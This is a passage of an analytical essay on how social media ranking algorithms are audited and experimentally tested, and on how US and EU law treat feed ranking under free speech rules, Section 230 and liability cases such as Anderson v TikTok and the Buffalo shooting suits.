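Measured amplification depends as much on the baseline as on the ranking. Suppose a woman follows a councillor who posts 45 times a day and a librarian who posts five times, and she looks at ten posts. A chronological feed would show her about nine from the councillor and one from the librarian. The ranked feed shows her eight and two. Compared with the chronological feed, it amplified the librarian by 100% and slightly demoted the councillor. Someone who thinks a fair feed would show five posts from each would find that the same ranking amplified the councillor by 60% and demoted the librarian by 60%.

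The choice of baseline affects the results of real audits too. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) used test accounts on X that followed a few partisan politicians and media outlets. Its baseline was the feeds of politically balanced test accounts. By this measure, Elon Musk was among the most demoted people in the feeds of left-leaning accounts. This means only that those accounts saw less of him than the balanced accounts did. X could have promoted Musk's posts to everyone and still produced this result, if it promoted them less to left-leaning accounts than to balanced ones.

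Researchers with no second feed for comparison have to estimate the reach a post would normally get, and that estimate depends on which factors they account for. In *Evaluating Twitter's Algorithmic Amplification of Low-Credibility Content* (2023), the estimated amplification of highly toxic tweets rose by 9.9 percentage points in one dataset and 15.2 in another when the analysis also separated tweets by toxicity.

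Chronological order is the most popular baseline, partly because users can often switch to it, but the algorithm can affect what appears in a chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues studied people who had previously avoided X's algorithmic setting and then spent seven weeks on it. Their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of similar people who had stayed on the chronological setting, because the algorithm had shown them accounts that they then followed. An auditor who used the altered feeds as a baseline would have missed part of the algorithm's effect. People also learn to write the kinds of posts that the algorithm ranks highly, and those posts appear in chronological feeds too.

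Every feed has a design, so there is no undesigned feed to compare the others against. This makes it harder to argue that an algorithm is biased, because that requires saying what an unbiased feed would contain. The engineering argument is much less affected, because it requires only that two designs a company could have used give different results.

### What people click and what they say they want

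Someone who believes that recommendation algorithms only reflect users' preferences could accept these findings and argue that the algorithmic feed reflects those preferences better because people use it more. If people's revealed preferences (what they click on) matched their stated preferences (what they say they want), a company could rank by clicks and honestly say that it was following its users' wishes.

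Twitter built its ranking algorithm to learn what each user responds to, and found in its own tests that people spent more time on the site with it. Milli and colleagues asked participants, for each tweet, whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it. Overall, participants slightly preferred the tweets chosen by the algorithm to the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they slightly preferred the chronological ones, by 0.18 standard deviations.

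What people say they want isn't necessarily a more accurate guide than what they do. Someone may say in a survey that he wants thoughtful articles about pensions and never open one. The researchers also tested a feed based on stated preferences, taking the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated and keeping the ten that person most wanted. This feed was less angry and less partisan, mostly because it left out tweets from the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the opponents stayed about as common as before. With only twenty tweets to choose from, half of them picked for engagement, we can't conclude much about how a whole platform would look if it ranked this way. The result does suggest that a company that switched to asking its users would be making another choice with consequences of its own.

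Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American X users how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, security and caring for others. A language model then judged which values the posts in their feeds expressed. The researchers compared users' values with those in their feeds using a correlation that is 1 when the two rankings match, −1 when they are opposite, and 0 when they are unrelated.

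People's own values had a correlation of 0.30 with the posts of accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the posts the algorithm promoted from among them. People had chosen accounts that roughly suited them, and the algorithm then tended to pick posts that suited them less. The mismatch was clear for Democrats, at −0.23, but the correlation for Republicans was close to zero, and slightly positive in a repeat of the study.

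Epstein and colleagues think replies may explain it. People mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but the posts they replied to fitted less well, perhaps because people reply when they want to argue. X's 2023 code gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like. A Democrat who kept arguing with conservatives could therefore have led the software to show them more posts by conservatives. This is plausible, but the researchers had only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and they haven't tested the mechanism in an experiment.

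If they are right, the feed does reflect what provokes the user. But it shows her posts that provoke her so prominently because somebody at Twitter decided that a reply should count for much more than a like.

Clicks also depend on where the software puts things. *Paper Skygest* (2026) describes a feed of academic papers on Bluesky, a social network similar to X. Users were four times as likely to like a post when it came first as when it came fifth or lower. This may be partly because better posts came first, but readers also see the top of a page more. Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems*, found that Twitter showed tweets with no likes 88% less than their baseline predicted. They counted the likes weeks after publication, so it is hard to know how much the lack of likes caused the low exposure and how much it resulted from it.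 As with the girl who liked chess, a company that doesn't correct for this will mistake the effects of its own earlier rankings for its users' tastes.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

The best-known experiments on how feeds affect people took place during the 2020 US presidential election. Academics designed them with researchers at Meta, which provided the data but could not veto the findings. In one experiment, reported in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) studied more than 20,000 consenting users on each platform (Facebook and Instagram) and moved a random subset to a chronological feed for three months.

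*First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that Facebook's chronological feed contained 69% more material from untrustworthy sources and 15% more political content than the ranked feed, but 43% less uncivil content. Untrustworthy sources supplied only about 2.6% of the average feed, so a 69% increase would take them to roughly 4.4%. Whether Facebook's ranking made the feed better or worse depends on whether one objects more to untrustworthy sources or to incivility, and editors disagree about that kind of question.

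Participants with the chronological feed also spent about a fifth less time on the platforms than those who kept the usual feed. They spent 37% more time there than the average American user, compared with 73% more for the usual-feed group.

People's beliefs did not measurably change. After three months the two groups were about equally polarised and equally well informed about politics. Other experiments from the same project had similar results. When researchers removed reshared posts from people's feeds, political news fell by more than half and people knew less about the news, but they were no less polarised. Reducing posts from politically like-minded sources had no measurable effect on attitudes either. The most recent paper, *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026), reports that cutting people's exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70% made no measurable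 difference to any of the many outcomes studied.

Some people conclude that critics have exaggerated the power of ranking, and they have a good case when it comes to short-term effects on political opinions. But the participants had already used these feeds for years, and three months may be too short to undo the effects. Everyone else's feed also stayed the same, so people kept writing posts to rank well under the usual algorithm.

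An editorial decision doesn't have to persuade anyone. Newspapers sometimes endorse candidates who lose, and the endorsement and the front page around it are still editorial decisions. The null results matter a great deal to the charge that Facebook divided the country, but they have very little bearing on whether it decided what people would see.

### The emergency changes

A year later, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), who weren't part of the project, argued in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the comparison had a problem because Facebook's feed wasn't running as usual at the time. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, and around the election Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its ranking, intended to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. Guess and colleagues hadn't reported these changes, though they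 had noted that a different ranking system might have given different results.

Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of Facebook news views that went to untrustworthy news was about 24% lower between election day and early March. They think this difference could account for a considerable part of the apparent benefit of Facebook's algorithm.

Rough arithmetic partly supports them. If the chronological feed had 69% more untrustworthy content than Facebook's own, then Facebook's had 41% less than the chronological one. If the emergency changes reduced the untrustworthy share by 24% throughout the experiment, then without the changes Facebook's feed would still have had about 22% less of this material than the chronological feed. So the changes might explain a little under half of the gap. This estimate is rough, because the two groups of researchers defined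 untrustworthy content differently and a surge of false claims after the election may have hidden part of the effect of Meta's changes.

The criticism weakens the finding about attitudes less. The experiment that cut untrustworthy sources by 70% found no effect on beliefs, so a somewhat larger difference between the two feeds seems unlikely to have revealed one.

The emergency changes are better evidence on the engineering argument than the experiment they interfered with. People at Meta thought a certain kind of material was dangerous in a certain month, so they changed the ranking to show users less of it. They later changed it back, and some Facebook employees said the reason was growth. It is hard to describe either step without saying that someone judged what deserved to be shown.

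### Switching the algorithm on

Nearly all the participants in the Facebook experiment were already using the algorithm, so the experiment could measure only the effect of turning it off. Gauthier and colleagues could also measure the effect of turning it on, because about a quarter of the X users they studied had been using the chronological feed. They randomly assigned every participant to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks.

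People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm changed their political views, but those who switched the other way did not. Of those who switched to the algorithm, 25% thought the criminal investigations of Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. They were also 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans considered important, such as inflation and immigration, and 7.4 points less likely to think well of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Across all the political questions combined, their views shifted 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. But neither switch had a detectable effect, on average, on which party people said they supported or on affective polarisation (dislike of people who support the other party).

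Of the people who switched to the algorithm, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account by the end of the experiment, compared with 8% of those who didn't switch. When people leave the algorithmic feed, they keep the accounts it led them to follow. This could explain why turning off Facebook's algorithm had so little effect, since its users had already been following accounts for years.

Another possible explanation is that people who had deliberately chosen a chronological feed may differ from other users in ways that affect how they react. They were a little older and better educated. The contrast remained after adjusting for such differences, but no survey measures everything about a person. The findings on political effects are also based on about 1,200 people, and most of the change seems to have been among Republicans and independents. A similar experiment on another platform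 would be very valuable.

The same study found that the algorithm made people use X more. Among those who switched to it, 82% used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The effect may vary over time. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated a chronological feed, which reduced retweets on average but increased them in about a third of the months.

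Nick Clegg has described the feed as a dinner that the user shops for and the algorithm cooks. The finding about follows complicates this comparison, because in 2023 X's algorithm also influenced which accounts users followed. Users still chose to follow these accounts and could unfollow them, so the choice was theirs in an important sense. But a company can't treat the follow list as independent evidence of what users wanted before its software influenced them.

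### Moving hostile posts up and down

Switching users from a platform's ranking to a chronological feed changes many things at once, so it can't isolate the effect of one kind of post. To do that, researchers have to build their own ranking. Until recently they needed the platform's help, but language models and browser extensions now let them do it independently.

In the summer of 2024, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues reordered the For You feeds of 1,256 X users in the United States. They described the experiment in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), and *Science* published the work the following year. When a participant opened the feed, an extension sent the posts to the researchers' server. A language model picked out the political posts and checked each for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party,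 support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between parties. The software moved any post that expressed at least four of them, which was about 11% of the posts in participants' feeds. The whole process took about three seconds.

In one experiment, software left participants' feeds unchanged for three days. For the next week, it pushed hostile posts far down some people's feeds and added more of them to others', while control groups kept their ordinary feeds. Participants rated their feelings towards supporters of the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder than theirs.

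Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility. That makes two degrees sound like a lot, but the true effect of seeing fewer hostile posts could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to four degrees. People reported less anger and sadness while reading, but not when asked again after the experiment. Their likes, reposts and use of X didn't measurably fall, and about three-quarters noticed no change in their feeds.

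A larger experiment tested whether such effects last. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) compared five alternative rankings with the platforms' own on Facebook, Reddit and X, following 9,386 people for six months around the 2024 election. One ranking moved compassionate or well-reasoned posts up and insulting ones down, and another added news from 95 outlets. Taken together, the five rankings narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other by about 1.5 degrees.

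Polarisation was one of ten outcomes that Stray and colleagues had planned to test, and only three of the ten changed significantly. They detected no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with opponents or support for political violence. People's experience of the platforms got very slightly worse. The extension couldn't alter feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, so a platform that made such changes itself might see bigger effects, but the effects measured in the study are small.

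People spent about 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. The increase on X is surprising. If X's own ranking had already maximised time on the site, a ranking that academics designed to make politics less bitter should not have increased it. X may have been aiming at something else, or it may have been doing a poor job of maximising time. Either way, it is harder to claim that commercial pressure left the company with only one commercially viable ranking.

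These two experiments also count against the argument from scale. Small groups of researchers applied a written content standard to every political post in thousands of feeds, fast enough that people could keep scrolling. But doing the same for two billion users would cost far more, and the models make mistakes.

### The same effect, with and without a purpose

Experiments on users can measure a ranking algorithm's effect, but evidence of whether anyone wanted that effect would be in the company's messages, meetings and code. Twitter's ranking favoured the mainstream right in six of seven countries years before Musk bought the company, and its managers at the time probably didn't plan this. Right-wing politicians may have written tweets that drew more replies. X's ranking still favoured conservative posts in the summer of 2023, under an owner with strong political opinions, but Gauthier and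 colleagues can't tell whether those opinions influenced the ranking.

That evidence exists for the alternative rankings. Piccardi and colleagues published their list of eight attitudes, so anyone can object to it. A campaigner who believes her opponents are a danger to democracy, and says so bluntly, might find her posts near the bottom of the feed and feel that the researchers had taken sides. She would be objecting to an editorial judgement, and she would know who had made it. If X had pushed the same posts down by accident while fixing a bug, nobody would have made an editorial judgement about them, but users would presumably still have warmed to their opponents by the same two degrees.

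## Whether a company can be an editor for free speech but not for liability

In 1960 supporters of Martin Luther King bought a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times* that contained some factual errors about the police in Montgomery, Alabama. A city commissioner sued the newspaper for libel. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) the Supreme Court made such suits very hard to win by requiring public officials to prove that a newspaper knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. But the Court took for granted that people could sue the *Times* for publishing words its advertisers had written.

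American law treats a newspaper as an editor for both free speech and liability, so the government can't dictate what it prints, but people can sue over it. Companies that run feeds want the protection without the liability. They argue that ranking is their own expression when a state restricts it, but that the posts are other people's content when someone sues.

Technology companies openly describe recommendation as editorial work when they claim both free speech protection and immunity from liability. CCIA (2026), an association of technology companies, argues in a court brief that the First Amendment protects "editorial and curatorial decision-making". A few pages later, it argues that Section 230 covers recommendations because recommending content is "a traditional editorial function". Google likewise argued in *Gonzalez* that Section 230 protects companies because they act as publishers.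 This position sounds odd, but Congress's reasons for passing Section 230 help explain it.

### The houseboat

Under the main rule in Section 230, no online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker of any information provided by ...". An "information content provider" is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the material. A second rule protects services that remove material they consider objectionable, if they act in good faith.

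Congress was reacting to two court cases. In 1991 a court held that CompuServe, an early online service, wasn't liable for a newsletter it carried, because it hadn't reviewed the contents and was more like a bookshop than a publisher. In 1995 a New York court held that a rival, Prodigy, could be liable for a user's post accusing a brokerage firm of fraud. Prodigy had advertised itself as a family service and screened its message boards for offensive posts, so the court treated it as a publisher. The rulings left services that screened posts more exposed to liability than services that didn't.

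Section 230 reversed the Prodigy decision. To do that, it has to cover services that make publishing choices, since those that made none were already fairly safe from liability. A federal appeals court read the law this way in 1997 in *Zeran v. America Online*, barring suits over a service's decisions "whether to publish, withdraw, postpone, or alter content". Most courts have followed that ruling.

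The words "treated as" also matter, because Section 230 governs how courts treat an online service in a lawsuit, not whether the service publishes anything. Similarly, a town could decide not to treat a houseboat as a boat when it sets mooring fees, but the houseboat would still be a boat.

A company can therefore be right that it is an editor for free speech and also that it is not liable as one. The First Amendment limits what a government may order an editor to do, while Section 230 limits whom an injured person can sue, and Congress could repeal Section 230 without changing the First Amendment. It may well be unfair that a company gets an editor's freedom without an editor's liability, but Congress made that arrangement, so objections to it belong with Congress.

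Congress didn't settle whether choosing a different set of posts for each user is part of publishing or something else the company does with posts it has published.

### Facebook as matchmaker

The first major appeals court decision on this question was *Force v. Facebook* (2019). Hamas had attacked several Americans in Israel, and the victims and their families sued Facebook, alleging that it had given Hamas a platform and that its algorithms had directed the group's posts to people likely to be interested in them. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states, ruled against them by two votes to one. The majority held that a service which uses an algorithm to arrange other people's posts is still their publisher, even when users haven't asked to see those posts, because any publisher connects material with an audience. A gardening magazine, for example,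 puts seed merchants in touch with gardeners.

Chief Judge Robert Katzmann disagreed with that part. According to Courthouse News' *Facebook not liable for connecting terrorists among users*, he imagined an acquaintance who has read everything by two authors, then calls one to pass on the other's number and say they would get along. You might call the acquaintance a matchmaker, but hardly the publisher of the other author's books. Katzmann thought Facebook's algorithms created the company's own message, that "you, specifically" will like something.

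TikTok described its feed's message in nearly the same words when it asked a California judge for free speech protection in the case about "addictive feeds". Its claim to protection depended on the feed conveying that message, whereas in *Force* such a message was a reason to hold a company liable.

Katzmann's comparison works best for the feature that worried him most, which suggested friends, groups and events. Facebook alone writes the words "People you may know" and decides whose face appears under them. A ranked feed is a harder case, because most of what the user sees there is the post itself.

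The law professor Eric Goldman hoped in *Second Circuit Issues Powerful Section 230 Win to Facebook* that the dissent might "quietly fade into oblivion", but judges who want to narrow Section 230 keep quoting it.

### Nylah Anderson's For You page

Nylah Anderson was ten when TikTok's algorithm put a "Blackout Challenge" video on her For You page. These videos encouraged viewers to choke themselves until they passed out and to film it. She tried the challenge and died. Her mother sued, alleging that TikTok knew the challenge was spreading, that its algorithm was showing it to children, and that some children had died.

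A trial judge dismissed the case under Section 230. In August 2024 the Third Circuit, the appeals court for Pennsylvania and its neighbours, revived it. Judge Patty Shwartz (2024), in *Tawainna Anderson v. TikTok Inc*, reasoned in four steps:

1. Section 230 protects a service only against claims about information that somebody else provided.
2. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, eight weeks earlier, the Supreme Court had described a platform's curated feed as the platform's own expression.
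3. TikTok's recommendation of the video to Nylah was therefore TikTok's own speech, or "first-party speech".
4. The lawsuit is about that recommendation, so Section 230 doesn't block it.

TikTok made the second step easy by conceding that the complaint described an algorithm just like those in *Moody*. *Let the Algorithm Speak*, a commentary from the Federalist Society, a conservative lawyers' group, says the free speech logic of *Moody* can "boomerang on the platforms". Shwartz also quoted Justice Clarence Thomas's criticism that platforms say they are "fully responsible for their websites when it results in constitutional protections" but disclaim responsibility when it could lead to liability.

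She limited the ruling by saying that if Nylah had searched for the video, TikTok might have looked more like a place that stored other people's material than a promoter of it. The decision also only allowed the mother to try to prove her case, and didn't find TikTok liable.

### The anthologist

The problem is the third step. Suppose a woman edits an anthology of poems, and one poem libels a dentist. The First Amendment protects her selection as her own expression, but she didn't write the poem. Under ordinary libel law, the dentist can still sue her because she published it. The law has long held editors liable for what they publish without treating them as the authors.

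Section 230 removed that liability for online services. If making an editorial choice about a post turns the post into the service's own speech, a service loses the protection exactly when it moderates posts as Prodigy did.

Shwartz's argument is hard to limit to recommendations, because *Moody* covered decisions about which posts to include and exclude as well as how to order them. A site that bans insults but leaves up the post about the dentist has made an expressive choice to include it. By Shwartz's reasoning, the dentist could argue that the whole collection, including that post, is the site's own speech. Section 230 would then protect only services that make no choices about what to include, like CompuServe, which won its case without Section 230.

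Shwartz left the question of hosting to the trial court, and Nylah's mother accepted that TikTok might be immune for merely putting the videos on the app. But if hosting and ranking are both expressive, expression can't distinguish them. EFF, a digital rights group, argued in its request for a rehearing that free speech protection and Section 230 protection "are not mutually exclusive". Goldman criticizes the ruling's consequences in *Bonkers Opinion Repeals Section 230 In the Third Circuit*.

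The text of Section 230 also poses a problem for *Anderson*. The services it covers include providers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content" and "organize" or "reorganize" it, so Congress evidently knew in 1996 that software might select content for people. A defender of *Anderson* can reply that this language defines who is covered, not what they are covered for, but it is still awkward for the view that a service loses its protection by picking and choosing.

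Judge Paul Matey reached a similar result for a different reason. He thought Section 230 protects a company that hosts other people's videos, but not one that distributes and recommends videos it knows could harm people. This resembles the older law on booksellers, who could be liable for a book only if they knew or should have known what was in it. Matey's argument doesn't depend on the claim that TikTok in any sense spoke the video, but he does have to reject *Zeran*, which held that a distributor is one kind of publisher and so is immune even after a warning. The meaning of "publisher" in 1996 is open to real dispute, and Matey's position is easier to defend than the inference from *Moody*.

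EPIC's *In Anderson v TikTok the Third Circuit applies questionable First Amendment reasoning* also welcomes the result and regrets the route.

### Charleston and Buffalo

Other courts have declined to follow *Anderson* in lawsuits over two mass murders. In 2015 a white supremacist killed nine Black people at a church in Charleston, South Carolina. The child of one victim sued Facebook, alleging that its algorithm had radicalised the killer by showing him racist propaganda to keep him on the site. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025) the Fourth Circuit threw the case out, comparing what the algorithm did to an editor's decision about which articles to put on the front page.

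In May 2022 an 18-year-old drove more than 200 miles to a grocery store in a largely Black neighbourhood of Buffalo, New York, and killed ten people. Survivors and victims' relatives sued Meta, YouTube, Reddit and others, claiming that the companies had designed a defective, addictive product. They conceded that the racist posts the killer had read were lawful speech, and that Section 230 protected the companies from liability for publishing them.

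A New York appeals court rejected this argument in July 2025 by three votes to two. In *Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc*, Justice Stephen Lindley (2025) wrote that courts must look at the theory behind a claim, not its name. He reasoned that the plaintiffs couldn't plausibly say the gunman would have murdered anyone if he had become addicted to cooking tutorials or cat videos. The content the gunman had read was essential to the case, so in Lindley's view the suit treated the companies as publishers of that content.

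He also thought *Anderson* would make platforms liable for every libel their users post. That slightly overstates its reach, since *Anderson* concerns what an algorithm promotes. But algorithms select most of the posts that most people see on TikTok or X, so the exception would cover much of what the law protects.

Like Google's lawyers in *Gonzalez*, Lindley used the scale argument to show that ranking is part of publishing. He wrote that the ranking "represents an editorial judgment" about what a user may want to see first.

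### Heads and tails

In his most quoted passage, Lindley describes the companies' position as "Heads I Win, Tails You Lose". In his view, the companies are always protected, by Section 230 if the posts are other people's speech and by the First Amendment if ranking turns the posts into the companies' own speech.

The First Amendment protects speakers from many lawsuits, but not all. In *Herceg v. Hustler* (1987), a 14-year-old had died after imitating a dangerous sexual practice described in a magazine article that warned readers not to try it. The court held that the First Amendment barred his family's claim. In *Weirum v. RKO* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station had offered a prize to the first listener to reach a disc jockey who was driving around the city. Two teenagers racing to catch him forced another car off the road and killed its driver. The station invoked the First Amendment and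 lost.

The Buffalo case is closer to the magazine case, since the plaintiffs accepted that the posts were lawful and nobody offered the gunman a prize. Nylah Anderson's case is less clear. It closely resembles the magazine case, but *Hustler*'s editors didn't pick the article for a particular ten-year-old after learning that other children had died. Even if her mother wins the argument about Section 230, she may still face a difficult argument about free speech.

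Lindley's First Amendment reasoning also has a weakness. *Moody* left open whether the First Amendment protects feeds that respond "solely" to how users behave. Lindley said this case was different because the plaintiffs alleged that the companies chose material to maximise the gunman's engagement. A year later, in the dispute over California's feed law, a federal judge took maximising engagement as a sign that a feed merely reflects its users' behaviour. The same practice can hardly show both that a company applies an independent editorial standard and that it doesn't.

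Justice Henry Nowak, dissenting, objected that Lindley's view would displace much of injury law. Doctors explain the risks of an operation in words, and manufacturers warn about ladders in words, yet courts hold both liable when they leave something out. He also denied that ranking for individuals was editing, because one group gets puppies and another gets "white nationalist vitriol", each "entirely ignorant" of what the other sees. A newspaper's readers can see what their neighbours are reading. But a direct-mail publisher also sends different things to different people, and few would deny that it publishes them.

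### Three judges who followed precedent reluctantly

The same pattern appears in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms*, in which Rohingya refugees sued Meta over the spread of hatred on Facebook in Myanmar. They alleged that the algorithm promoted toxic posts and taught users to write more of them. Judge Ryan Nelson (2026) illustrated the theory with two invented posts by one user. A recipe for fish curry gets little attention, while a false story about a Rohingya conspiracy gets angry comments, so the algorithm shows the story to more people and the user learns to post more like it.

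All three judges on the Ninth Circuit panel ruled for Meta in April 2026 because, under that court's earlier decisions, "matching users with content is publishing conduct". They also said those decisions had gone too far. Judge Marsha Berzon, joined by Judge William Fletcher, asked the full court to reconsider whether Section 230 covers recommendations. The third judge, Nelson, wrote separately that judges had turned the law into an all-purpose shield. The plaintiffs asked for a rehearing, which Meta opposed, according to Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*.

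*Anderson* is in a small minority of decisions, but the majority's support for the broad reading is weaker than the count suggests. Many of these judges follow it because they think it binds them, whether or not they agree with it.

### What New York's highest court left open

On 23 November 2026 the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, ended the Buffalo case against the social media companies by four votes to three. The unsigned opinion held that the plaintiffs hadn't shown that the designs used by Meta, Google and Reddit legally caused the murders, because the gunman's acts were "so extraordinary as to sever the causal chain". The court dismissed the claims against Discord, Twitch, Amazon and 4chan because the complaints never explained what was addictive about those services. It didn't adopt Lindley's reasoning about algorithms.

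Goldman (2026), in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*, describes the vote as effectively 3-1-3, with Judge Caitlin Halligan as the one. She agreed with the dissenters that the plaintiffs had properly alleged that the companies designed addictive products. But the addiction had harmed the gunman, who then spent a long time planning to harm others, and she knew of no court that had held provocative content to be the legal cause of a violent crime. A footnote limits the ruling to cases where the addicted person harmed somebody else. Goldman thinks the majority added it to win her vote. He also speculates that the long dissent was the majority opinion until Halligan changed sides.

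Halligan's remarks on Section 230 may matter more in later cases. In 2011 the same court had ruled that Section 230 covers "traditional editorial functions". Halligan wrote that this "does little to answer" whether what modern platforms do is such a function. She is right that the older test can't settle that question alone, because the 2011 case was about a blog post that anyone could read, and people disagree about whether a personalised feed is the same activity on a larger scale.

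Judge Jenny Rivera, writing for the three dissenters, thought a jury should decide whether mass shootings had become common enough for the companies to foresee one, according to Dunya News' *Social media companies not liable for Buffalo mass shooting* (2026). Peltz (2026), in *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*, reports that the dissenters also quoted the gunman's diary, in which he called himself an online "addict". The diary is much stronger evidence that he couldn't stop scrolling than that scrolling made him a murderer, since a great many teenagers could have written the same line.

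### Speed filters and endless feeds

So four of the seven judges accepted, at least as a starting point, that ranking and the features around it might be product design. On this theory a feed is a product like a car or a lawnmower, not speech or publishing, and its maker has a duty to make it reasonably safe.

The theory's best precedent is *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). Snapchat offered a filter that printed a user's speed on a photo or video, and young people allegedly drove dangerously fast to get a high number. The Ninth Circuit let parents sue Snap over a crash that killed their sons. Snap had made the filter itself and could have withdrawn it without altering anyone's posts.

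That suggests a test of whether the company could have avoided the harm and still shown users the same posts. It plainly could have by changing some of the features in the Buffalo complaints, such as notifications in the middle of the night, weak parental controls and obstacles to deleting an account. Endless scrolling and autoplay are less clear, and even Nowak admitted that claims about them "tangentially involve third-party content". Ranking fails the test because a ranking algorithm with a different design shows people different posts.

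Lindley's cat videos suggest a second test, which is whether the harm would have happened with different content. A girl who sleeps four hours a night because her feed never ends would be just as tired if it showed only cat videos. If another girl develops an eating disorder after her feed fills with dieting videos, cat videos wouldn't have caused it. Lawyers for injured users have good reason to describe the second kind of case as if it were the first.

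In 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harming a young woman's mental health. Meta asked the judge to throw out the verdict, arguing that she was addicted to other people's content and not to the platforms, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. The two seem hard to separate completely, because people wouldn't scroll a feed without content, but the same videos on DVD wouldn't have kept her up all night.

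Procedure matters nearly as much as doctrine in these cases. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 gives companies a defence to liability but no immunity from being sued, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*. Meta therefore couldn't appeal on this ground before a trial over social media addiction. Masnick objected that Section 230's main value had always been getting bad cases dismissed at once. A small website that would win after three years of legal fees may prefer to settle, or to stop hosting comments. But without a trial, outsiders are unlikely to learn how a company's algorithm chose what a child saw.

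### Four combinations

Whether free speech law protects ranking is a separate question from whether people can sue over it, so there are four possible positions, and each has supporters.

| | People can't sue over ranking | People can sue over ranking |
|---|---|---|
| **Free speech law protects ranking** | CCIA, EFF, Lindley | Shwartz in *Anderson* |
| **Free speech law doesn't protect ranking** | The Fifth Circuit in 2022 | Nowak, and anyone who regards ranking purely as product design |

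When Section 230 doesn't block a lawsuit, the plaintiffs must still prove that the company was at fault and caused the harm. The Buffalo plaintiffs couldn't meet the causation requirement.

The top right is the position of an ordinary newspaper, which has free-speech protection and is liable for what it publishes. It appeals to people who think power and responsibility should go together. Congress could pass a coherent law that treats platforms this way, but *Anderson* is less convincing as a reading of Section 230.

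A company that is an editor for neither purpose is roughly in the position of a telephone company, which has to carry everyone's calls and isn't liable for what callers say. When the Fifth Circuit upheld Texas's social media law in 2022, it reasoned that platforms could hardly claim a publisher's rights if Congress had said in Section 230 that they shall not be treated as publishers or speakers. But a company's status under a liability law doesn't settle its status under the First Amendment, and the Supreme Court rejected the Fifth Circuit's view that moderating posts isn't speech. Platforms also differ from phone companies because they decide whose messages you see first.

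Two rulings together treat a company in California as a publisher when people sue over its feed, but not as a speaker when the state regulates that feed. In the refugees' lawsuit over Myanmar, the Ninth Circuit ruled that matching posts to users is publishing, so people can't sue over it. The August 2026 order on California's feed law held that predicting what a user will like isn't expression, so the state can restrict it. The rulings don't strictly contradict each other, because a company can publish something without adding a message of its own. The combination would suit a legislature that wants to regulate feeds itself and keep juries out of it, though nobody seems to have planned it.

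The bottom-right box fits a notification sent at two in the morning very well. It is a poor fit for a rule that demotes racist posts, because *Moody* protects such rules and any duty to write a better one would be a duty about what people may read. One company could belong in different boxes for different parts of its product, and courts have begun to distinguish between those parts.

### The European Union's definitions

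European law avoids some of this confusion by giving the two activities different names. The EU's audiovisual media directive, revised in 2018, defines "editorial responsibility" as effective control over both the selection of programmes and their organisation in a schedule or catalogue. Broadcasters and Netflix both have it. By definition, a video-sharing platform doesn't have it for videos that users upload, even though the platform determines how they are organised, "including by automatic means or algorithms".

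On this definition YouTube's ranking isn't editing, because users decide what goes into the catalogue. This is a narrow sense of "selection", since a viewer whose feed shows her twenty videos out of billions might reasonably feel that somebody has selected them. But it serves the drafters' purpose, which was to give platforms lighter duties than television channels. Platforms must still take measures to protect children from harmful videos and the general public from incitement to violence.

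The directive also states that editorial responsibility doesn't necessarily imply legal liability under national law. So the EU's legislators, like Congress, accepted that a company can be an editor without being liable.

Liability depends on different rules. Since 2000, a European company that stores users' material has been exempt from liability for it, as long as the company doesn't know the material is illegal and acts quickly once it does. These rules are now in the Digital Services Act. In *Google France* (2010), the EU's Court of Justice added that the company's role must be neutral, meaning "merely technical, automatic and passive". A company loses the exemption if it plays an "active role" that gives it knowledge of the material or control over it.

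In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the court said that eBay would be playing an active role if it helped sellers by optimising the presentation of their offers or promoting them. Read broadly, that could cover every recommender system, since they all promote things. The court moved away from that reading in a 2021 case about YouTube. It held that a platform doesn't gain specific knowledge of illegal videos just because it automatically indexes videos and recommends them based on users' profiles.

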